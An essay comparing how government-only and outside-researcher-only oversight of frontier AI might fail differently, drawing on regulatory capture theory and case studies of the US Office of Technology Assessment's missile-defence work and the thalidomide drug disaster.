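# Whether AI oversight by governments alone and by outside researchers alone fails in different ways

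## The two kinds of oversight and how each could fail

AI oversight means checking, from outside the company that builds an AI system, whether the system is dangerous and whether the company keeps its safety promises. It matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because their developers know far more about them than anyone else does. Evaluators are the bodies that test models or review safety claims. Some are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and others are private, such as the non-profit METR. Many proposals would use both, on the theory that each will catch what the other misses, but that only works if the two fail in different ways.

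Under state-only oversight, government bodies alone have the staff, access and tools to check a technology. Under outsider-only oversight, only independent researchers, non-profits, journalists or volunteers do the checking. "Access" covers whatever an overseer may see, including internal data, unreleased models, staff and documents. Auditing firms that a developer picks and pays fit neither description well. They tend to be lenient because they want the developer to hire them again, according to *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024).

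Pure examples of either kind are rare. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that the split between public and private work varied widely. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. In nuclear cybersecurity, public inspectors and the operators' own staff both collect evidence, which the public body then judges. "Alone" is therefore used loosely here to mean that one side has nearly all the working capacity, even if the other has a formal role or an occasional say.

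### Four steps

Oversight can prevent a harm only if the overseer looks for it, is able to see it, reports it, and gets someone to act.

Overseers can miss harms that they don't make it a priority to look for. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety work neglects addiction and the loss of human skills because company-led initiatives and technical research set its agenda. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private audits that would cover addiction to AI but deliberately leave out the gradual loss of skills in people who rely on it, though they do not object to others auditing for that.

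Outside testers can see only what their access allows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside tests of frontier models have worked through an external interface, where the tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Those outputs may not show that a company is supervising its own internal AI agents badly.

An overseer may find a danger but be unable to report it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of independent evaluation that evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access for the tests.

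An overseer can get someone to act most easily if it has compulsory power, the legal authority to demand information or stop a product without the company's consent. An overseer without this power has to persuade someone who can act, such as the company, a court or a legislature. An accurate report protects people only if it leads to action, but studies of auditing sometimes leave out this step (Stein and colleagues do so for brevity).

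An overseer can also be wrong in two directions. One is a miss, where it fails to raise a real danger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests commercial face-recognition software. Although it had the software, it failed for years to measure differences between demographic groups, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It therefore overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It began measuring these differences only after an outside audit called Gender Shades.

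A false alarm is an overseer's warning that later evidence does not support. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet* that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Governments raise false alarms too. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. A blind spot is a kind of harm that an oversight arrangement regularly fails to look for, see, report or act on, so a single miss or false alarm does not amount to one.

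### Why the failures might differ

Governments and outside researchers might fail in different ways because they have different resources. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler called the power to coerce the one basic resource that the state shares with no citizen. Stein and colleagues also expect public bodies to get deeper access than private auditors because they have security clearances and legal mandates, which matters when a test might reveal how to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

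But officials answer to politicians. CAISSI's staff was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The public also cannot check tests that are kept secret, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another printing of the same wire story. Governments also have their own interests in the industry they oversee. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an opinion piece, notes that global technological dominance is the stated policy of the US administration, and that federal testing concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government in that position would probably be weak on harms unrelated to security, and on any finding that embarrasses it or slows down a national champion.

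Outside researchers don't need government approval to publish. Raji and colleagues credit third parties with some of the most striking discoveries of bias in algorithms, and say their work led to voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the withdrawal or redesign of products. In each of those cases, though, a company, a court or a legislature had to take the last step.

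Outsiders depend on other people in less visible ways too. METR gets early access to models and computing credits from the companies it evaluates, as Hatheway notes. Donors decide which questions get staff. Outsiders also need public attention, because publicity is often their only way to get action, and slow, dull harms attract little of it. Funding can lead to false alarms as easily as to silence. Lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, for example, had paid Wakefield. So outsiders will probably fail mostly because they can't see a problem or can't get anyone to act on it, and governments mostly because they don't speak up or don't look beyond their remit.

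Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision partly because governments and private bodies have "different incentives, expertise, and failure modes", but they state this as a premise. Research on other public agencies gives it some indirect support. Prendergast's *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* compares internal overseers, who share an agency's bias against the people it serves, with external ones, who make officials so anxious about investigations that they change how they work. Los Angeles police officers, for example, appear to have responded to heavier oversight by doing less to fight crime. The difference Prendergast describes is in how oversight distorts officials' behaviour, which is not quite the same as a difference in what overseers miss.

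### Capture

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of the politicians who control it. It may then fail to act even when it has the power and the evidence. Scholars usually trace the idea of capture to Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears there.

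Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry may want the state to subsidize it, keep out new competitors, limit substitute products, or help fix prices. Voters would reject most of these favors if they voted on each one directly. But voting on every issue would be far too expensive, so voters give representatives wide discretion, which lets an industry seek favors that voters would reject.

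Stigler's example was trucking. By 1930 trucks were taking freight from the railways, and US states had begun to limit how much a truck could weigh or carry. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Stigler then compared weight limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, because trucks competed poorly over long distances. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states.

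The example supports a more moderate claim than the thesis makes. The railways mattered, but so did farmers and the public's interest in its roads. This looks like an industry bargaining with other groups and getting only part of what it wanted. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler was also writing about rules that make firms richer, so a version of capture theory based on knowledge is more useful for explaining why inspectors fail to notice a danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators know less than firms do and find it hard not to defer to them, and stresses that this can happen without corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, a wide gap in information between industry and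 regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. The 2025 framework adds that regulators can also be lobbied by the many established groups whose income AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. A regulator captured by AI developers would tend to miss dangers, while one captured by the groups that AI threatens would tend to raise false alarms.

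The same can happen to overseers outside government. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to run its next test has a reason to avoid offending it. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel this pressure even when nobody censors them. Shared views may influence evaluators as much as money does. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff, and warns of a "monoculture" in which both groups hold similar views about which risks are real. Academics can also want favours from the state; Stigler counted universities among the more skilful seekers of federal money. But there are many outside groups, so a company that wins over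 one non-profit has not won over the rest, unless they all share the same funders, training and terms of access.

### The rival hypothesis

On a simpler account, the difference between governments and outsiders hardly matters, because both know only what the company discloses and so fail in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers as largely controlling what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results. If that is right, a civil servant and a non-profit researcher see the same information.

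The state's position in AI gives this account some support. Hatheway wrote in May 2026 that US government testing relied on voluntary agreements with developers. A tester who needs the developer's agreement has, in practice, no power to compel testing. Official status also does not guarantee the means to test. Adan and colleagues reviewed three joint testing exercises by a ten-member international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute translated and annotated test data and later designed tasks, but there is no record of it running a model itself.

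Unlike a non-profit, a government can change the law and demand what a company will not volunteer. But officials will not know to ask for a document if they do not know it exists.

Evidence could distinguish the two hypotheses. If the type of overseer matters, governments and outsiders should fail at different steps, and one should sometimes catch a problem that the other misses at about the same time, with much the same evidence available. The face-recognition case seems to fit this pattern, although Raji and colleagues chose it while arguing for a larger role for outsiders. If only disclosure matters, both groups should miss the same dangers, nearly always at the step of seeing, and should learn of them only when an accident, a leak or a court case reveals the facts. Better access should then help either group about equally.

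The most telling cases are those in which the overseer had the evidence and failed anyway, because they count against the disclosure account. A drug agency, for example, may have the damaging reports in its own files. Anyone may read open-source code, so a company's silence cannot explain why nobody found a flaw in it. Each hypothesis may also hold for part of the process. Governments and outside researchers may start out equally uninformed, then fail in different ways once they know something.

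### The choice of cases

The cases come from technology assessment, drug safety, open-source security and AI. Each was chosen because one side held most of the working capacity and records survive of what it looked for, saw, published and changed. In the older cases, later evidence also shows who was right. As of December 2026, there is mostly no such evidence yet for frontier AI, so those cases have to be judged by the evaluators' conduct instead of the outcome.

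These cases are hand-picked, and well-known ones are mostly failures. Many industries got rigorous oversight only after a disaster, as Brundage and colleagues recount; US law did not require approval of drugs before sale until a medicine called sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people in 1937. An overseer who quietly persuades a company to fix a fault leaves little to write about. The cases can therefore show how an arrangement fails, but not how often. The comparison by Stein and colleagues describes who audits but does not measure how well they do it, so it does not fill that gap.

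The distortion is probably uneven. When a government agency fails badly, an inquiry often follows and publishes documents, but nobody investigates when volunteers never get round to an audit, so the failures of outsiders may be under-recorded. False alarms are also hard to count, because if a warning keeps a product off the market, the evidence that would have proved the warning wrong may never exist. Drug harms turn up in patients, sometimes years later, while a software flaw is in the code from the day someone writes it. Differences between a drug agency and a group of volunteer programmers may therefore owe more to the field than to who does the oversight, so comparisons within a single field deserve the most weight.

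## Technology assessment: the US Office of Technology Assessment and missile defence

Technology assessment means working out what a new technology can do, what it would cost and what side effects it might have, so that decision-makers need not rely on its promoters. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this purpose in 1972. Members had to vote on technical programmes, and many of the experts who could explain those programmes worked for the executive agencies that ran them. OTA started work in 1974 and produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors, before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

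OTA was a government body that often had to check other government bodies' claims, so it is an awkward example of state-only oversight. It is still a useful one because in the 1980s OTA, the Pentagon and outside scientists all assessed President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles.

### How OTA worked

A board of twelve legislators, six from each party and six from each chamber, governed OTA. The board decided which full studies OTA would do and approved each one before release. Requests came from congressional committees, the board or OTA's director. The staff also went looking for requests. Warner (1984) reports that a Senate aide described OTA as continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies. Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* is a hostile but detailed account for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

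In 1984 OTA had a budget of just under $15 million and about 145 permanent staff, some 100 of them scientists, engineers, doctors or lawyers. It finished 15 to 20 full reports a year. Each took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about half a million dollars on average. Outside experts did much of the work under contract. Each major study had an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work, and up to 100 other reviewers might read the draft.

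An OTA report set out options for Congress, with the likely effects of each, but did not recommend one. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explained this neutrality as a survival strategy. OTA served many committees and both parties, and taking sides could turn any of them against it. An adviser who serves only the president has much less reason to stay neutral. If Bimber is right, a government overseer's neutrality depends heavily on which part of the state it serves.

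OTA had no power to stop a programme. It could only inform the people who voted on the money.

### Ashton Carter's paper

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". One much-discussed design was a fleet of satellites that would destroy Soviet missiles with lasers during the first few minutes of flight. At that stage a missile is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads, as many as ten.

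Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, reported that some fifty specialists had studied the goal for five months and concluded that it "probably could be done". This account comes from *The War Against "Star Wars"* (Jastrow 1984), a defence of the programme by the physicist who founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. OTA asked Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became secretary of defense, to assess it separately. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) drew on full access to classified information and was far more pessimistic.

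Carter counted a defence as near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 per cent of the Soviet arsenal. This standard was generous, since 5 megatons over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people. Even so, Carter judged the prospect of such a defence "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He left open whether a weaker defence, such as one that protected missile silos, would be worth having.

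The number of satellites became the most disputed figure in the debate. Carter imagined satellites that each carried a 20-megawatt laser and a 10-metre mirror. Keeping at least one within 4,000 kilometres of every Soviet missile field would take 32 positions in orbit. Only about three would be near the Soviet Union at any moment, so roughly one satellite in eleven could be used in an attack. At a typical range of 2,000 kilometres, a laser would need 1.7 seconds to burn through a missile, so it could destroy about 90 missiles in the roughly 150 seconds before their engines stopped. To stop all 1,400 Soviet missiles, the defence would need about 15 lasers overhead and about 160 in orbit altogether.

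Carter then changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 160 |
| Soviet missiles burn as slowly as the existing SS-18 | 90 |
| Twice as many Soviet missiles | 320 |
| All Soviet missiles in one region | 500 |
| Missile skins six times harder to burn through | 960 |
| Fast-burning Soviet missiles | 800 to 1,600 |
| Lasers 100 times brighter | 20 to 30 |

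Most of this range depends on how the Soviet Union would respond. Carter's pessimism rested much more on those responses than on the baseline of 160. The Soviet Union could carry out most of them with technology it already had, whereas nobody had yet built a suitable laser, even in a laboratory.

### The Pentagon's demand

The paper came out on 24 April 1984, the day before a Senate hearing on the subject. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and on 4 June the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA's director, John Gibbons, to withdraw it. Gibbons consulted three experts: Charles Townes, a physicist who had led two Pentagon task forces; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research. They praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and OTA followed their advice.

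Warner objected that all three reviewers were already unsympathetic to the programme. In a letter to Physics Today, a critic also wrote that OTA refused to name them to the Pentagon and sent it a one-page summary that did not answer the technical criticisms. If so, the Pentagon could not tell whether the reviewers had checked the disputed calculations.

At least one of those criticisms was serious. Carter assumed that the number of satellites would have to rise in step with the number of Soviet missiles, which could let the Soviet Union defeat the defence by building more missiles. Physicists at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, calculated that the number of satellites would rise only with the square root of the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles would require twice as many satellites. According to Jastrow, Carter had grouped the satellites in clusters, and they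 would do more good evenly spaced. The Los Alamos result makes building more missiles a weaker Soviet response, but it does not address fast-burning missiles.

Warner also had a point about procedure. Carter's study was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without asking the board. Politicians and journalists nevertheless quoted it as OTA's official verdict. Warner also accused Carter and OTA's staff of revealing secrets, because they had shown the draft to an Army office but never obtained formal clearance. An internal Pentagon inquiry found nobody in the department "deliberately culpable".

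OTA could refuse to withdraw the paper because it answered to Congress. The Pentagon could only ask it to do so, whereas it could have ordered the withdrawal of a study of its own.

### The outsiders' estimate

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a non-profit group that campaigned against missile defence, published its own assessment in March 1984. Its panel included Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division of the wartime atomic bomb project; Richard Garwin, who had sat on the science advisory committee of three presidents; and Noel Gayler, a former director of the National Security Agency. According to excerpts in The New York Review of Books, the number of laser stations would be "in the thousands" and launching them would cost more than $70 billion. The basic calculations did not depend on classified information.

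According to Jastrow, the panel's exact figure was 2,400 satellites, which a UCS spokesman lowered to 800 in testimony to Congress and the group later lowered to 300. The excerpts give no exact figure, so the 2,400 and the 800 come only from Jastrow, an opponent of the group. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) gave the figure of 300 themselves in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, a *Scientific American* article published that October, where they wrote that "some 300 such lasers" could destroy the 1,400 Soviet missiles if everything worked perfectly. They did not mention in that passage that their panel had put the number in the thousands seven months earlier.

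Jastrow traced the error to two oversights. The panel had treated all the Soviet missiles as if they stood in one place, though they were spread along an arc of 5,000 miles. It had also overlooked that some satellites would be closer to their targets and could destroy them faster. Secrecy explains neither mistake. The Pentagon had printed a map of the missile fields in a public booklet, and Carter's paper reproduced it.

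After the corrections, the UCS and Carter estimates were fairly close. Bethe and colleagues assumed missile skins could absorb about 20 kilojoules per square centimetre, while Carter assumed 10. In Carter's model the number of satellites rises in proportion to that figure, so doubling it raises the number from 160 to 320. Jastrow preferred an estimate of 90 from Livermore, another government weapons laboratory. Carter's table also gives 90 if Soviet missiles burn slowly, so part of the remaining disagreement may have been about the missiles rather than anyone's competence.

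UCS made a bigger mistake about a different weapon, a beam of fast hydrogen atoms. It estimated that the machine to produce the beam would weigh 40,000 tons, far too much to put in orbit. According to Jastrow, the correct figure was about 25 tons. A UCS spokesman conceded the point at a Senate hearing within weeks of publication, but he described it as a matter of widening the beam after it left the accelerator, so a senator could easily have missed that the estimated weight had fallen by a factor of 1,600.

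Jastrow did not think UCS had meant to deceive anyone. He thought scientists check a result less carefully when it agrees with what they expected, and the panel already believed that missile defence would make nuclear war more likely. He seems right, but the same applies to Pentagon specialists whose programme depended on the answer, and to Jastrow himself. UCS was also both an assessor and a campaigner. In May 1985 it launched a campaign against SDI with an appeal from more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). A group campaigning against a plan weakens its own case by announcing that the plan is cheaper than it had thought. Jastrow complained that a popular science magazine was still printing the 2,400 figure months after the report.

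The errors did not change the main conclusion, which was the same as Carter's, and later events supported it. In 1993 the government replaced SDI with a more modest programme, having never put a missile-killing laser into orbit. The panel's political forecasts are harder to judge. It warned that a race to build missile defences would all but end the chance of negotiated cuts in nuclear weapons. The superpowers signed treaties to cut them in 1987 and 1991 while SDI research continued, but neither side had deployed a space-based defence, so the treaties do not test the forecast as UCS stated it.

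Agreement between UCS and OTA is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two assessments were not fully independent. Carter had co-chaired a UCS forum on space defence and thanked Bethe and Garwin for their help with the OTA paper. Bethe and colleagues adapted one of Carter's tables. OTA then put Carter on the advisory panel for its full study of missile defence. By Warner's count, critics of SDI on that panel outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one. Few people understood the subject well enough to assess it, and many of them knew each other.

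### What secrecy cost

The American Physical Society, the professional body of US physicists, tried to combine independence with access. Its study group included scientists from government weapons laboratories and received classified briefings. In its report, published in 1987, the group concluded that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that an informed decision about such weapons would require a decade or more of intensive research. The group had finished the report the previous autumn, but the government's security review delayed publication by more than six months. UCS, which received no classified briefings, did not face this delay.

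OTA ran into the same obstacle. Congress had asked it for a classified study of whether SDI could work and survive an attack, together with a public version. OTA delivered the classified study at the end of August 1987. The public version, *SDI* (1988), did not appear until the following May, and it lacked the last three chapters, which the Pentagon had refused to clear. Those chapters covered how an enemy might deceive the defence or attack its satellites, the central issue in the dispute. OTA printed their tables of contents and summarised their conclusions in the first chapter. In the preface, it complained that the refusal withheld nothing adversaries did not already know and that it "stifles rational public debate in the United States".

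Carter had written four years earlier that an unclassified paper could give a fully adequate picture of the subject. The difference may be partly that the Pentagon's designs had become more specific. The dispute over Carter's paper probably contributed too, since Warner reported that it had led OTA and the Pentagon to begin drafting a stricter clearance procedure. Legislators could still consult the full classified study, but voters and outside scientists could not see the detail supporting its argument, in which they might have found mistakes.

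Even with the cuts, OTA's report described problems that SDI's managers, in another part of the government, had not looked for. They and their contractors had made no serious study of what would happen if both superpowers had similar defences in space, which might reward whichever side struck first. OTA expected the first version of the system to stop between a few and a modest fraction of the warheads in a Soviet attack. It also saw a significant risk that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, because nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The report's advisory panel included both Garwin and a Los Alamos scientist who later became SDI's chief scientist, so OTA had at least heard from both sides.

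### The abolition of OTA

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government. The new Congress stopped funding OTA, which had 143 full-time posts and an annual budget of $21.9 million when it closed in 1995. Some Republicans called it wasteful, slow to add anything new, and biased against their party. Others disagreed, including the Republican representative Amo Houghton, who protested that Congress was giving up unbiased knowledge about science and technology.

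The closure was probably not revenge for OTA's work on missile defence. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on OTA's board, had worried in March 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking on such partisan subjects, but OTA survived for eleven more years and its budget grew. Closing one of its own agencies was also an easy way for Congress to show that it was serious about saving money. Few legislators had a strong reason to fight for OTA, because the neutrality that had kept it from making many enemies had also won it few committed supporters.

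Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. It stopped funding the agency, which it could do without finding that any report was wrong. OTA had no defence against this, because it relied on Congress for the protection that let it defy the Pentagon.

Nothing replaced OTA for several years. In 2002 Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began a small trial programme of technology assessments. GAO expanded this into a full Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019, with the equivalent of 49 full-time staff, and the team has since grown to more than 100. GAO is much larger than OTA was and audits spending across the government, so it would be harder to abolish in a single budget. Rebuilding something close to OTA's capacity still took about a quarter of a century.

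### Could universities and think tanks have done the job?

One argument for closing OTA, with some merit, was that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. OTA bought much of its expertise from universities and companies, and that expertise still existed after OTA closed in 1995. Outside scientists reached the main conclusion about missile defence at about the same time as Carter, without any classified information. Outsiders also checked OTA itself, as when Warner's report for Heritage exposed weaknesses in its procedures that OTA had little reason to publicise.

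The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Heritage Foundation each had a position to defend. A legislator who read both would have learned a good deal about the weaknesses of each side's case, but would still not have known which estimate of the number of satellites to believe. OTA put weapons scientists and critics on the same panel, saw the classified studies and answered the question a committee had asked. The American Physical Society could do some of this, but only with the Pentagon's cooperation, and it had no duty to study whatever Congress needed next.

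Congress's decision to build up an assessment team inside GAO also suggests that universities and think tanks had not filled the gap left by OTA. This is not proof, since legislatures sometimes create offices they do not need, but it is what one would expect if outside advice was plentiful yet hard to use.

### Ordinary people and the Danish model

Richard Sclove helped found the Loka Institute, a non-profit that promotes public involvement in science. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), he argued that OTA consulted experts and organised interest groups but had no way of including the considered views of lay people. Its panels could include a trade union official or a consumer advocate, but not someone with no stake or title. Experts can calculate how many warheads a defence would let through, but they have no special authority on how many would be acceptable. Carter set the acceptable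 limit at 100 megatons "for the sake of discussion", and conceded that no analysis could determine what it should be.

Sclove's alternative was participatory technology assessment, in which ordinary citizens study a technology and judge it themselves. He proposed a network of universities, science museums and non-partisan research groups to organise this across the United States alongside expert studies. The best-known model came from Denmark, where a public body that became the Danish Board of Technology ran "consensus conferences" from 1987. At each one, about fifteen lay people read briefing material, questioned experts in public and wrote a report for parliament and the press. The first dealt with genetic engineering, and parliament afterwards left animal gene technology out of a national research programme.

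Lay panels may catch harms that specialists do not rank highly, such as a loss of privacy or of skilled work. They are less likely to notice a technical error such as putting all the missiles in one place. They also do not protect the organisation that convenes them from losing its funding. The Danish state withdrew the Danish Board of Technology's core funding from 2012, and the board survived only by becoming a private foundation that has to find its own projects and clients. Despite its different method and considerable international prestige, the board had depended on the yearly budget as much as OTA did.

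### Calls to bring OTA back

Hillary Clinton promised to work to restore OTA during the 2008 presidential campaign, and Representative Rush Holt argued for restoring it the following year. House Democrats tried again to bring it back in 2019, when the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said he would refuse to sign any budget that left OTA out. More recent advocates have had AI in mind. The British writer Jamie Susskind argued in *The Digital Republic* (2022) that Congress needed the office for its expertise on subjects such as AI and online privacy.

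A revived OTA would give Congress its own source of advice on frontier AI, separate from the executive branch's AI testing centre, but it would not automatically have access to more information. In the 1980s, OTA's staff could read the government's secrets about missile defence because they were working on Congress's behalf, whereas most secrets about frontier AI belong to companies. In its 2025 technology assessment of generative AI's environmental effects, GAO could not establish how much energy and water the technology used, because developers generally did not report the details.

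## Thalidomide and Mediator: drug harm without a state monitor, and with one that did not act

OTA and its rivals had to work from calculations because the missile defence they argued about was never built. Evidence about medicines comes from the people who take them. But it appears one patient at a time, in hospitals that have little contact with one another, and each doctor sees too few cases to draw a firm conclusion.

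Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines already on sale for signs of harm. It exists because pre-sale trials are too small to show rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5 per cent chance of including no injured patient, and one or two injuries would look like chance. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and most end before slow-developing damage appears.

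### How scattered reports become a signal

The main method is spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a drug has caused harm sends a report to a national centre. Staff there judge how plausible the link is by asking whether the symptom began after the first dose, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether something else could explain it. A possible link that deserves investigation is called a signal. A few similar reports may be enough to establish a signal if the injury is otherwise very rare.

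In a large database, staff can also check whether an injury makes up an unusual share of a drug's reports. Suppose *a* reports about a drug mention the injury and *b* mention something else, while *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is then:

[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

If 10 of a drug's 200 reports (5 per cent) mention liver failure, compared with 1 per cent of reports for other drugs, the ratio is 5. A common rule of thumb is to treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are three or more reports and a statistical test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio does not measure risk, because the database leaves out everyone who took the drug without trouble.

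It also leaves out most of the people who were harmed. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94 per cent. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, only 4 per cent of 674 Canadian cases reached the national monitoring programme. Doctors mostly report what they already suspect, and news coverage can inflate the reports about one drug, a bias noted in *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*. Both can distort the ratio, whereas neglecting every kind of harm equally would only shrink the counts. A drug that makes a common illness more common, as the painkiller Vioxx did with heart attacks, may produce few reports because doctors blame age or smoking.

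In spontaneous reporting, people outside government notice the harm, and a state body collects the reports and decides what to do. Thalidomide prompted the first such systems, which the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark set up in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

### Thalidomide in West Germany

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan. West Germans could buy it without a prescription as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. Its makers and their partners sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. If a woman took it during the few weeks when an embryo's limbs form, the drug could stop those limbs from growing. Thalidomide injured some 5,000 children in West Germany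 and at least 10,000 worldwide.

Those figures come from *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, which also describes a country without effective drug laws or regulatory oversight. A company could launch a medicine without showing any authority that it was safe. No government office collected reports of side effects either, so oversight was left almost entirely to outsiders, the doctors who happened to notice harm.

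The first harm doctors noticed was nerve damage. Leslie Florence, a British doctor, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* at the end of 1960 about patients who had taken thalidomide for between eight months and two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that they had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities and cramps at night, and that they improved after they stopped taking the drug. German doctors had been sending Grünenthal similar complaints since 1959. In August 1961 some West German states responded by requiring a prescription for the drug, but it stayed on sale.

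The birth defects took longer to explain. By 1961 doctors in several German cities were seeing babies whose hands grew almost directly from their shoulders, a condition called phocomelia that most of the doctors had never seen before. They considered genes, pollution and nuclear fallout as possible causes, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. Thalidomide was hard to identify as the cause because a mother might have taken only a few tablets eight months before the birth, and might not have thought of a sedative from the chemist as a drug.

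In June 1961 the lawyer Karl Schulte-Hillen, whose son and niece had both been born with shortened arms, asked Widukind Lenz for help. Lenz, a paediatrician and geneticist in Hamburg, began tracing affected families and asking the mothers what they had been exposed to. When several mentioned Contergan, Lenz went back to others and asked about it directly. This is a risky way to gather evidence, since people remember more when prompted, but the injury was so rare that the pattern was hard to dismiss. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal with his suspicion on 15 November 1961 and raised it at a meeting of paediatricians three days later.

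The obstetrician William McBride had delivered several malformed babies at a Sydney hospital that year and had come to suspect the same drug. In a letter published in *The Lancet* on 16 December, he reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, against about 1.5 per cent of babies normally, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. Lenz replied in January with 52 cases he had seen himself and 115 more that other doctors had reported by letter. Neither doctor had a proper comparison group, but the case was strong because two people who had never worked together had reached the same conclusion on different continents.

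### How the drug came off the market

Grünenthal withdrew Contergan within eleven days of Lenz's telephone call, but only after pressure from a state ministry and a newspaper. At a meeting on 24 November with officials of its home state, North Rhine-Westphalia, the company refused to withdraw the drug and offered to add a warning for pregnant women. The officials threatened a ban. Two days later the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported the suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

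The withdrawal in Germany also did not bind anyone elsewhere. Thalidomide stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September of that year, although the warnings were already public.

Lenz and McBride could not see Grünenthal's files, which by mid-1961 held hundreds of reports of nerve damage. The files contained no tests of the drug on pregnant animals because the company had not done any. Prosecutors later seized the files and put company staff on trial in 1968, but the case ended without a verdict in 1970, after Grünenthal had agreed to pay 100 million marks in compensation. Earlier access to the files would have shown that the company was advertising a toxic drug as harmless, and that might have been enough to stop its sale. It probably would not have revealed the birth defects, because the evidence for those was in maternity wards and mothers' memories.

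The failure in West Germany was mainly that, for four years, nobody had the job of counting malformed births or comparing cases between hospitals. Once one doctor, a lawyer and the families began investigating, they found the cause in five months. Secrecy made matters worse, but it does not explain why the search started so late or why an affected father had to start it.

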